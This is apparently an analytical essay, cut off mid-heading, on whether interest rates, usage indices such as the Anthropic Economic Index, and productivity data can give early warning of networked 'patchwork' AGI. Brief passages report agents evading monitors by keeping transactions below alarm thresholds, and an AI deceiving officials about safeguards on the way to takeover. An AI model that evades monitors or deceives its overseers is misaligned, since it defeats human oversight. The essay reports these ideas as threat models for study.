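# Economic and usage indicators as early signals of ecosystem-wide AI capability

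## What is ecosystem-wide capability, and why look for it outside tests?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, with limited human direction. Agents can pass work to other agents, buy services from them and build on their output, even when those agents belong to someone else. Ecosystem-wide capability is what this connected population of agents, tools and services can do together, rather than what one system can do alone. Economic and usage indicators are figures from AI's ordinary use, such as how much work people hand over to it, which occupational tasks it performs, which paid jobs it finishes and how much agents pay one another. It is an open question whether these figures can reveal a rise in ecosystem-wide capability before anyone has measured it directly.

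Developers and outside evaluators usually measure capability directly. They take one system, fix its tools and budget, give it tasks with known answers or a scoring guide, and count its successes. This requires a system that someone can submit for testing. A network of agents belonging to thousands of companies and individuals has no owner who could do that. Its membership also keeps changing, and no tester could hold its tools or spending constant.

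Gharbawi argued in *The gathering swarm*, an August 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, that benchmarks for individual agents will miss intelligence that arises from their interaction. He added that this intelligence may build up in small increments, so regulators should not count on catching it early. Much of his support comes from analogies with ant colonies, neurons and human societies, which make the idea easier to understand but don't show that software agents behave this way.

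*Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) makes the point more precise with a mathematical model in which agents meet in pairs and each chooses to go ahead or defer. If both go ahead, each loses 1. If both defer, each gets 3. If only one goes ahead, it gets 6 and the other gets 2, an average of 4. Agents with no signal about whose turn it is settle into a random mix of the two choices and average 2.5 each, so a reliable split into leaders and followers raises the average by 1.5 per encounter. Each agent carries a visible summary of its past behaviour, which its partner reads, with some error, to work out which role to take. Roles form and sustain themselves when the product of four quantities exceeds one: how long the summaries persist, how much evidence an agent can weigh before acting, how faithfully the channel between agents transmits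 the summaries, and how strong the shared conventions are.

Because the four quantities multiply, an operator can push their product past one by improving the channel alone, without changing any agent. A test of any single agent would return the same score before and after. This result comes from a stylised game and is not a measurement of deployed agents, but it shows that a group can become more capable without its members becoming more capable.

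Researchers can test some groups of agents from the inside, even when the group has no owner. *Superminds Test* (2026) describes "probing agents" that researchers control and release into MoltBook, a platform where more than two million agents post, comment and react to one another. The probes post chosen material, and the researchers measure the response. At the lowest of three levels, they check whether agents reach better solutions through discussion than they do alone. But these probes measure only one public forum, and the work that agents do for paying customers mostly happens elsewhere.

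### The patchwork hypothesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a general-purpose AI system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. In most safety research, AGI is a single system built by a single developer. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that it may instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. They call this patchwork AGI.

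Their example is a financial analysis report. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses those numbers to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a summary. In this example, the group can produce a financial analysis that none of the four agents could have produced alone.

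The example illustrates the mechanism well but the hypothesis less well, because one capable agent with a search tool, a document parser and a code interpreter may not need B, C or D. When Tomašev and colleagues described the limits of individual agents, they noted that most models could manage software tasks that take a skilled human less than three hours. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported up to 27 hours for public models, on a newer and harder set of tasks. As single agents improve, a network has to do more to count as adding capability.

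Tomašev and colleagues' stronger argument is that a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose cheaper models that are good enough, and that demand supports many specialised agents and the software that routes work among them. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent let agents find and use tools and one another. How dense this network becomes depends on how cheaply firms can replace human labour with agents. It stays sparse if deploying an agent stays expensive, but if the friction falls close to zero, they expect the agent economy to grow complex very quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can build safeguards. Economic figures therefore track adoption, which is one of the causes of collective capability, as well as the effects of that capability, and this is the best reason to think the figures are relevant at all.

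*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, gave an earlier picture of distributed AI. It described advanced AI as an expanding collection of services such as translation, design and planning. Specialised services combine into complex ones, and some services only coordinate others. Drexler called the end state Comprehensive AI Services. In a 2018 talk, reproduced in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI but doesn't suggest a single agent, since he saw agents as products of the system.

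Four years after *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler conceded that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single general technology, the large language model, turned out to translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He still held that developing and coordinating general services amounts to general intelligence by any behavioural definition. He also pointed out that developers keep adapting general models to narrow roles because it makes them cheaper and more reliable. This fits the patchwork hypothesis too, since a network of specialists can consist of copies of one model in different roles.

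Researchers disagree about whether such an assembly would count as *general* intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) imagined a "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs, and argued that it would not qualify because it could not necessarily handle arbitrary new problems or transfer learning from one domain to another. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialised experts does qualify, because human expertise is itself mostly brittle and domain-specific, and a definition that excludes the archipelago would exclude most human achievement. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) suggests that an assembly might even do better than one model, because it can break a task into parts and give each part to an agent with a suitable bias. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) extends the idea to fully automated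 corporations of AGI agents whose joint ability exceeds any member's.

The dispute over the word matters less for early warning than it seems, because a network that does the work of a bank's analysts has the same effect on the bank whichever side is right. Early warning depends on whether anyone would notice such a network.

Tomašev and colleagues' criterion is that a network routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough cognitive domains to count as general. They would look for three signs:

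- the hardest tasks that the most capable coalitions of agents finish are getting harder;
- new collaborations between agents yield new kinds of ability at a measurable, perhaps rising, rate;
- in the map of which agents deal with which, some dense and stable sub-networks form and persist.

Tomašev and colleagues also warn that patchwork AGI may not arrive at a clear moment. Skills could accumulate slowly, or capability could jump when a better orchestrator connects existing agents more effectively. If growth is continuous, observers would have to follow the trend as well as watch for a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hired humans for narrow or physical tasks as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives.

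All three signs require data that hardly anyone holds. Mapping the dealings between agents requires a log of them. Showing that a coalition outperforms its members requires a single-agent baseline, meaning what the best available agent achieves alone on the same tasks with the same budget. Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a controlled market with permanent identities and a tamper-proof ledger, which would supply much of this data. On the open internet, each company holds only its own slice of the record, so economic and usage figures are the substitute. The proposed market already includes one such figure, since a rapid increase in the frequency of transactions between agents could trigger an automatic slowdown.

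### Judging AI by the work it does

The idea of measuring AI by its economic effects predates today's AI agents. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, suggested replacing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation, with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can do the jobs people ordinarily do. In a passage quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*, he added that the fraction of jobs machines can do would then measure progress. His lecture slides list sample jobs, including receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner.

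A network of systems could pass Nilsson's test as easily as a single model, because the test does not depend on how many systems do the job, so a pass would not show which had done it. According to MIRI, Nilsson then decided that what counts is the ability to automate jobs, whether or not anyone has automated them, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as making buggy whips did. That is a sensible definition of intelligence, since a firm may keep its staff for reasons unrelated to what machines can do. But it means the test no longer measures changes in the economy. MIRI suggested making the definition precise with a vocational exam for each important job, and a network without an owner would have no one to enter it for these exams.

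OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The plural "systems" could include a network of AI systems. But because the definition requires "most" such work, it would exclude a network that could do a third of it, even though that network would matter enormously. The words "highly autonomous" could also exclude a mixed case in which agents direct the work and hire people for parts of it. The charter also doesn't say how to count the work. OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on present questions of power.

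Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a more concrete test in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI receives $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. It would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run marketing. A human may approve some steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman intended a pass to serve as a warning that AI had entered a new phase, and in July 2023 he thought a pass could be as little as two years away.

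This test suits a network fairly well because an agent that bought design from one service and logistics from another would pass on the same terms as an agent that did everything itself. The sum in the account is also hard to dispute. But the test covers only one venture, which somebody has to start and report. A single success could owe a lot to luck, and success in retail is weak evidence of broad capability. Collective capability could also spread widely without producing a large profit for anyone, because a thousand sellers with equally good agents would compete the profit away.

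### Four families of indicator, and how to judge them

The figures now available are of four kinds. Usage records are AI companies' own data on what customers ask for and how much of a task they hand over. Measures of occupational automation match AI's uses and abilities to the lists of tasks that make up jobs, so they come closest to Nilsson's fraction. End-to-end completion is the share of whole pieces of work that AI finishes to a standard the buyer or user accepts, without a person repairing the result. Measures of transactions and activity volume cover payments between agents, text processed, web traffic, and computing capacity in use.

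Economists separate leading indicators, which move before the change they are used to detect, from lagging indicators, which move after it. Building permits are a leading indicator because builders in most places need a permit before breaking ground, so the number of permits tends to change direction months before construction employment does. Unemployment tends to lag because employers often keep staff for a while after orders fall.

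Permits also illustrate the three criteria by which to judge an indicator of AI capability:

- Timeliness is how soon after a change in capability the indicator moves and reaches the public. Permit counts do well on the equivalent measure, since statistical offices can publish them monthly.
- Noise is movement in the indicator that has causes other than capability, including manipulation. Permits jump when builders rush to file before a stricter building code takes effect.
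- Coverage is the share of all relevant AI activity that the indicator takes in. Building work that needs no permit never enters the count.

An indicator is leading only in relation to a particular later event. The number of paid jobs completed by agents lags capability, because it cannot rise until agents can do the jobs, and it will usually rise later still, since firms take time to reorganise around a new tool. But it may still lead mass layoffs, or the emergence of a network able to do serious damage, and that could be enough for a warning. Drexler used the term in this relative sense when he called the automation of AI research and development a leading indicator of technology acceleration, because the automation comes after the tools that make it possible and before the faster progress it brings.

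Watching an indicator can also make it noisier. Goodhart's law holds that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A company that wants to look advanced can inflate its activity figures. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to hide their activity instead, spacing out transactions to stay just below the level that would trigger an alarm. They therefore want the trigger conditions to be kept secret and changed over time.

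## How long does a new capability take to show in economic figures?

Suppose a combination of AI agents becomes able to settle an ordinary car insurance claim, from the first photograph of the damage to the payment. The insurance industry's figures will change only after someone discovers that the agents can do this, an insurer reorganises its claims department around them, the department's costs or output change, and a statistical agency collects and publishes the numbers. For electric power, this sequence took around forty years. Nobody knows how long it will take for AI agents, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether a long delay is reassuring or dangerous.

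### The steps from ability to statistic

Discovering whether a new capability is useful takes time because tests resemble work only loosely. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the exam mostly rewards retrieving and applying memorised information, so a high score is weak evidence of being able to practise law. They think the only sure way to learn whether an application is useful is to build it and try it with professionals. This is slow for a single product, and for agents that belong to several companies it may not happen until a customer connects them.

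A firm that has found a promising system still has to trust it before using it. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic, which looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis, so the answer had leaked into the test. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. The two researchers also looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

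Reorganisation can take the longest. The economic historian Paul David found that electric dynamos barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they had redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Even widespread use may change output only slightly. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it rarely, so it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Together, these ranges imply that AI made the affected hours about 25% more productive, but those hours were too small a share of the total to raise average productivity much.

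Publication also adds a delay. The US government releases its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends and revises it later, and more detailed surveys can take a year or longer. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons (the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts) were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so a year-old figure describes agents with about a tenth of today's horizon, and a three-month-old figure describes agents with a little over half of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), concludes that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s. It recommends following several leading indicators in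 real time, an approach closer to quantitative finance than to ordinary technology forecasting.

### Why productivity can fall first

New technology can lower measured productivity for a while before raising it. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

The dip comes from the way accountants treat reorganisation. An insurer might have 100 employees who settle 100,000 claims a year. If it moves ten of them to redesigning the claims process around AI agents, the other 90 settle 90,000 claims. Statisticians still count 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten are building something valuable. Statisticians would count a new office as an investment, but they mostly count a new way of working as a running cost. Later the 100 employees settle 150,000 claims a year, and measured productivity rises sharply.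 That rise is somewhat exaggerated too, because the redesign was never counted as part of the capital that produced it.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) reports Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate that, after correction for this unmeasured investment, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) was 15.9% higher than the official measure by 2017. That estimate concerns earlier computing technology, since language models were not economically significant in 2017. The AITG paper puts the lag for major general-purpose technologies at up to 20 or 30 years. For a single firm adopting AI, it assumes that most costs come in the first 12 to 18 months and that the value arrives over 24 to 42 months. There is also some direct evidence of the dip for AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing that most early adopters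 of industrial AI went through short-run disruption to production and then improved.

The J-curve is a good reason not to treat flat productivity as proof that AI can't do much. But a useless technology that firms spend a lot of time trying to use would produce the same dip, so productivity figures during the dip are nearly worthless as an indicator of capability in either direction. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), which tries to measure how far economic activity is moving to agents, therefore avoids inferring productivity gains from adoption figures.

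### The slowest task limits the whole

AI progress can also fail to show in economic figures because most work consists of many tasks, and the ones that AI can't do continue at human speed. This would be true even if every firm reorganised overnight. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this weak-link argument to AI and economic growth. They argued that essential tasks that are hard to improve limit output, however good the technology becomes at everything else.

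The arithmetic is simple. Let *s* be the share of the work that AI does, measured by the time it used to take people, and let *k* be how many times faster than people the AI does it. A job that used to take one hour now takes (1 − *s*) hours of human work plus *s*/*k* hours of AI work, so overall speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

| Share of work done by AI | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast |
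|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

When AI does 80% of the work, making it ten times faster raises overall speed only from 3.6 to 4.8, which the insurer would see as an improvement of about a third. Even infinitely fast AI would raise it only to 5, because the other fifth of the work would still take as long as before. Keeping the AI's speed at 10 but raising its share of the work to 99% brings overall speed to 9.2. At the bottom right of the table, automating the last 1% of the work doubles overall speed from 50 to 100.

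So output can change fairly little during years of rapid AI progress and then jump when AI takes over the few remaining tasks. This matters particularly for networks of agents, because a network can add capability by supplying a specialist for the step where a general agent keeps failing. Such a specialist might look unimpressive in any test and still raise output substantially.

The formula assumes that the remaining human tasks are all necessary and stay as slow as before. In practice, an insurer might drop a manual check, or apply it only to large claims, once the check becomes the main cost. Firms have a strong incentive to reduce bottlenecks, so the real path is probably less flat at the start and less abrupt at the end than in the table.

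### Could the decisive moment come before growth moves?

These delays matter more if AI could become dangerous before it has large economic effects, and Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that it could. He was responding to the common practice of defining AI progress by economic growth, for instance by asking whether world output will double in four years before it first doubles in one. He wrote that people should care instead about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI.

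AI could cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects the two to coincide has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays similar. He gives several reasons to expect a gap. Accelerating the world economy requires automating a great many jobs with AI that is cheaper than the people who do them, whereas a single system that costs a million dollars a day could still be worth running as the power behind a political faction. New factories take years to build, but political or military takeovers can be quicker. Rival governments might keep their best AI off the market. An AI with bad aims might not need to seize anything at first if it could persuade the right officials that existing safeguards worked and that the critics were paranoid.

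Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on analogies like this one, and the case for a gap doesn't depend on it.

One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to be catastrophic, so growth should accelerate somewhat before any catastrophe. Kokotajlo replied that noticeably faster growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could well be able to cause a point of no return. Paul Christiano, who had proposed the test based on doubling times, was unconvinced. According to Kokotajlo's later review of the post, Christiano expected AI products to have far shorter development cycles than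 earlier products, so firms could use them to speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but kept his position, and went further than in 2020 by saying that the point of no return would probably come before the acceleration. In a reply to a commenter, he also conceded that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP, since growth should accelerate there first, but he thought most of his points still held.

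I find his argument that the two events could happen at different times persuasive, but a list of scenarios can't establish which is more likely to come first.

Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, argue that AI methods can improve suddenly, but that benefits and risks both arise mainly when people deploy AI, which happens slowly for the reasons already described. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which they published in September 2025, describes a long causal chain between capability and impact, with many points at which people and institutions can intervene. If they are right, slow diffusion is itself evidence about risk, because AI has few opportunities to do great damage when few organisations have handed consequential decisions to it, and there is time to respond to the failures that do occur. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when share prices suddenly collapsed. Automated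 trading is thought to have played a part, and the crash led to new curbs on trading.

They also don't expect AI to automate a vast part of the economy all at once. When a task is automated, its price tends to fall, people move to tasks that are not yet automated, and the set of economically valuable tasks changes.

The comparison with electricity is open to challenge because agents, unlike dynamos, can help reorganise the firm that adopts them. They can write the software that connects them to its records and draft the new procedures, so better agents should shorten the reorganisation as well. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different criticism. It accepts that impacts may well arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't show AI is continuous with earlier technologies. The weak-link arithmetic supports that criticism, since it predicts a slow start even when a jump is coming.

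In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed what should be inferred from slow diffusion. Their argument about jobs rests on diffusion, but their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They note that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. They still prefer strengthening defences to restricting AI releases, but they accept that AI-assisted cyberattacks might upset the balance for a time and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

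The two accounts therefore disagree less about the statistics than their titles suggest. On both accounts, ordinary growth and employment data can't warn of a cyberattack or of a takeover that begins inside an AI company. These data are more relevant to the harms that come with AI's spread through ordinary business. Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar division, with security measures responding to evidence about capabilities and workforce policy responding to labour-market effects.

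Patchwork AGI falls somewhere between these cases. Many of Kokotajlo's scenarios involve one very capable system or a small group of people controlling it, which could leave little trace in commerce. A network's collective capability, by contrast, depends on adoption, so adoption and transactions should rise first. GDP may still lag for the reasons above, but figures from earlier in the chain are more likely to change in time to give warning than they would be for a secret project in one laboratory.

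### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial prices might avoid these delays, because investors trade on what they expect. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should already be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer, or dead, have less reason to save today, and when people save less, borrowers must pay higher interest rates. Chow and colleagues' *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) develops this argument into a formal theory.

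A simple version of the relationship is

*r* = *ρ* + *p* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *p* is the yearly probability of extinction, *g* is expected growth in consumption, and *γ* is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With *γ* equal to 1, investors who came to expect growth of 10% a year over the next 30 years instead of 2% would push the 30-year real rate up by 8 percentage points. An extinction risk of 8% a year would have the same effect. The appeal of the signal is that utopia and catastrophe both move it upwards, whereas they could move share prices in opposite directions.

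Because rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when the three economists wrote, they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Halperin still held broadly the same view in March 2026, in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms, and far below what he would expect if investors foresaw growth of 30% a year. He cautioned that a rise in growth to 5% would be astounding but hard to detect from interest rates.

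Later work has challenged the theory's most basic prediction, the direction of the effect on interest rates. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which different households own different assets. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The rate can fall because the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. Uncertainty about the future can also lower rates, because people save as a precaution.

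Government debt adds another complication, because faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make US bonds safer to hold. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the fundamental value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion, and that Treasury yields would fall by about 0.7 percentage points if markets fully priced this in.

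Bond yields have also moved in the opposite direction from the one the simple theory predicts. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To separate good news about AI progress from bad, they checked whether forecasters on the Metaculus website moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later around each release. The falls were concentrated around releases where forecasters moved the date earlier.

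With *γ* equal to 2, the simple formula implies that the average release would have lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Neither is an obvious response to a better chatbot, so Andrews and Farboodi also discuss the rival explanations, but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. They do conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, since the releases moved the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI.

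Meanwhile, real rates have gone up. In August, *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, Reuters, 2026) reported that inflation-adjusted borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade. *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the US 10-year real yield at 2.92% on 16 November. The rise looks like belated support for Chow and colleagues, but it could have several other causes.

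Many estimates of the natural real interest rate, the level that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI explains the rise by adding up the changes in four estimates over the three days around each piece of AI news. The four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained perhaps a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle. Their method would miss gradual changes in beliefs between announcements, so it doesn't rule AI out.

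AI companies' borrowing may be pushing yields up more directly. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports on a study of 14 bond issues by five large technology companies, carried out by economists at AMRO, an organisation that monitors Asian economies. They found that the 10-year Treasury yield rose by about 0.038 percentage points more on days when a bond issue was announced than on other days. The five companies issued around $160 billion of dollar debt in the first nine months of 2026, a fifth of what the US Treasury raised in long-term securities. If borrowing is the main way AI raises yields, interest rates reflect how much companies are spending on data centres, and that spending could turn out to be a mistake.

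Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits instead, because long-term yields barely changed when AI shares fell in early November. But MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reports that yields fell sharply in October as AI shares dropped and investors moved quickly into safe Treasuries, then rose again on fears that the Federal Reserve would raise rates. The two sell-offs were a few weeks apart and had different effects on yields, so I wouldn't put much weight on either. Policymakers also disagree. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who raised his estimate of the natural rate because of higher productivity, while the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI holds inflation down, which would imply a lower natural rate.

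Interest rates are available daily and respond to the whole economy, so they score well on timeliness and coverage. But they are noisy, and economists disagree about which direction would count as a warning. Halperin uses them more narrowly, to rule out an imminent explosion of growth, but that use also looks less secure if Maresca's model is even roughly right.

Share prices are an alternative, and Kokotajlo thought the market value of leading AI companies was a significantly better proxy than world output. Prices may well move early. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) suggests that markets may already be pricing in the upward part of the J-curve before the economy has got through the dip. But a company's value also depends on competition and on how much of the gain its customers keep. In February 2026 a fictional memo dated June 2028, describing mass layoffs of white-collar workers, went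 viral, and some observers blamed it for a fall in the stock market. If they were right, prices fell without any change in what AI could do. A network of agents could also gain an ability that no investor had noticed, which would be worse for early warning because prices would not move.

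## What do AI companies' usage records show?

A company that provides a commercial AI model handles every request to it, so the company can learn within hours that customers have started using the model for a new kind of work, while everyone else has to wait for the company to publish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have all published studies of what people ask their models to do. The longest-running series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which began in February 2025 and covers Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

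### How a usage index is made

Suppose the owner of a bicycle shop pastes a year of sales figures into Claude and asks why revenue fell in May. The conversation enters the index only if it is in Anthropic's sample. For the March 2026 edition, *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer website, and 1 million from its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude.

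An automated system anonymises the conversations, and researchers see only totals for groups of them. To produce those totals, Claude reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it. The main question is which task the conversation matches in O\*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks, so Claude narrows the choice in stages, from broad groups down to a single task. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a similar study at Microsoft, points out that choosing a single task also assigns the conversation to a single occupation. For example, the shop owner's question might match a task that O\*NET lists under financial analysts. Anthropic then publishes the share of all conversations that matched each task.

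The label therefore describes the task, not the person. When Anthropic linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their usage for its June 2026 edition, 23% of respondents were managers, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers may mostly use Claude for other things. Management is also hard to recognise in a chat log, since a request to summarise a report looks the same whoever sends it.

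The classifier also sorts conversations by how much of the work the user hands over. In automated use, the user gives Claude a whole task and adds little further input. This category includes single instructions, such as "translate this document", and feedback loops, in which the user sends back short corrections. In augmented use, the user stays involved by refining the work over several rounds, asking Claude to check something they have done, or asking for an explanation.

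In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) added five measures, which Claude also produces by answering questions about each transcript:

- task complexity, for instance how long a person would need to do the task without AI;
- skill level, such as the years of schooling someone would need to understand the user's prompt and Claude's reply;
- purpose, which is work, coursework or personal use;
- autonomy, meaning how much Claude decides for itself;
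- success, meaning whether Claude did what the user wanted, in Claude's own judgement.

| Edition | Sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude.ai | 57% of use augmented, 43% automated |
| September 2025 | Claude.ai and, for the first time, the API, August 2025 | 77% of business API use automated, against about half on Claude.ai |
| January 2026 | Claude.ai and the API, November 2025 | More than 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai, with the ten commonest making up 24% of use; augmented use just over half |
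| March 2026 | Claude.ai and the API, 5–12 February 2026 | Ten commonest tasks down to 19% of Claude.ai use; augmented use up slightly |
| June 2026 | Continuous daily sampling, spring 2026 | More autonomy in Claude Code than in chat; more text processed for better-paid work |

Anthropic took about two months to publish its November data and six weeks to publish its February data, which is fast by the standards of official statistics. But it last updated the index on 26 June 2026, so by December the newest figures were more than five months old. Time horizons grow almost threefold in that time at the rate METR reported in November.

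### Why chat looked less automated as models improved

Anthropic released two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, between the start of the November sample and the end of the February one. Several measures of Claude.ai use fell between the two samples, when an early indicator of capability should have risen. The average US wage for the matched tasks fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90, the schooling needed to understand the prompts fell from 12.2 years to 11.9, and the time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. Augmented use rose slightly because more users asked Claude to explain something or check their work.

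Anthropic attributes much of this to changes in who was using the website and what they used it for. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Personal use rose from 35% to 42% as casual users signed up and asked about sport, shopping and home maintenance. Programmers were also moving to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose traffic counts as API use.

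A hypothetical example shows how this can reverse a trend. Suppose Claude.ai has 100 conversations, 50 of them automated. A better coding agent comes out, and users move ten automated jobs to it, plus five that they used to work through step by step and now hand over completely. Claude.ai keeps 85 conversations, 40 of them automated, so its automated share falls from 50% to 47%, while the share across both products rises to 55%. If 15 new users then each ask Claude.ai for football results, and the classifier labels those conversations as learning, the automated share falls to 40% on Claude.ai and 48% overall, even though users still automate every job they automated before.

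Experience also affects the figure. People who had held an account for at least six months were less likely than newer users to give Claude a single instruction and let it do the rest, and they brought work that required more education. So augmented use can rise because people have learned to use the model better or because they are attempting harder tasks.

The automated share also fell sharply in the API figures in February, even though businesses use the API to build automatic processes. By then Claude Code made up much of the API sample, and it splits a coding job into many small requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. Each request contains little evidence of how much the user handed over at the start, so the fall may reflect how the data were classified more than a change in how customers used the API.

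The June edition found that Claude's autonomy, rated from 1 to 5, averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap came from users delegating more of the work within the same kinds of task. For example, when the output was a blog post or article, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt.

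Claude Code users choose the most capable models more often, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Among conversations with the mid-range Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. This makes delegation a noisy indicator of capability, because a company can raise it by giving an existing model a better interface.

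The same edition found that conversations matched to better-paid occupations used more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations matched to their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. The pattern has large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations matched to pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. People also contributed more to the better-paid work, so heavy token use doesn't mean that the model worked without them. Conversations matched to the top third of occupations by wage had 1.53 times as many turns as those matched to the bottom third.

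### What OpenAI and Microsoft count

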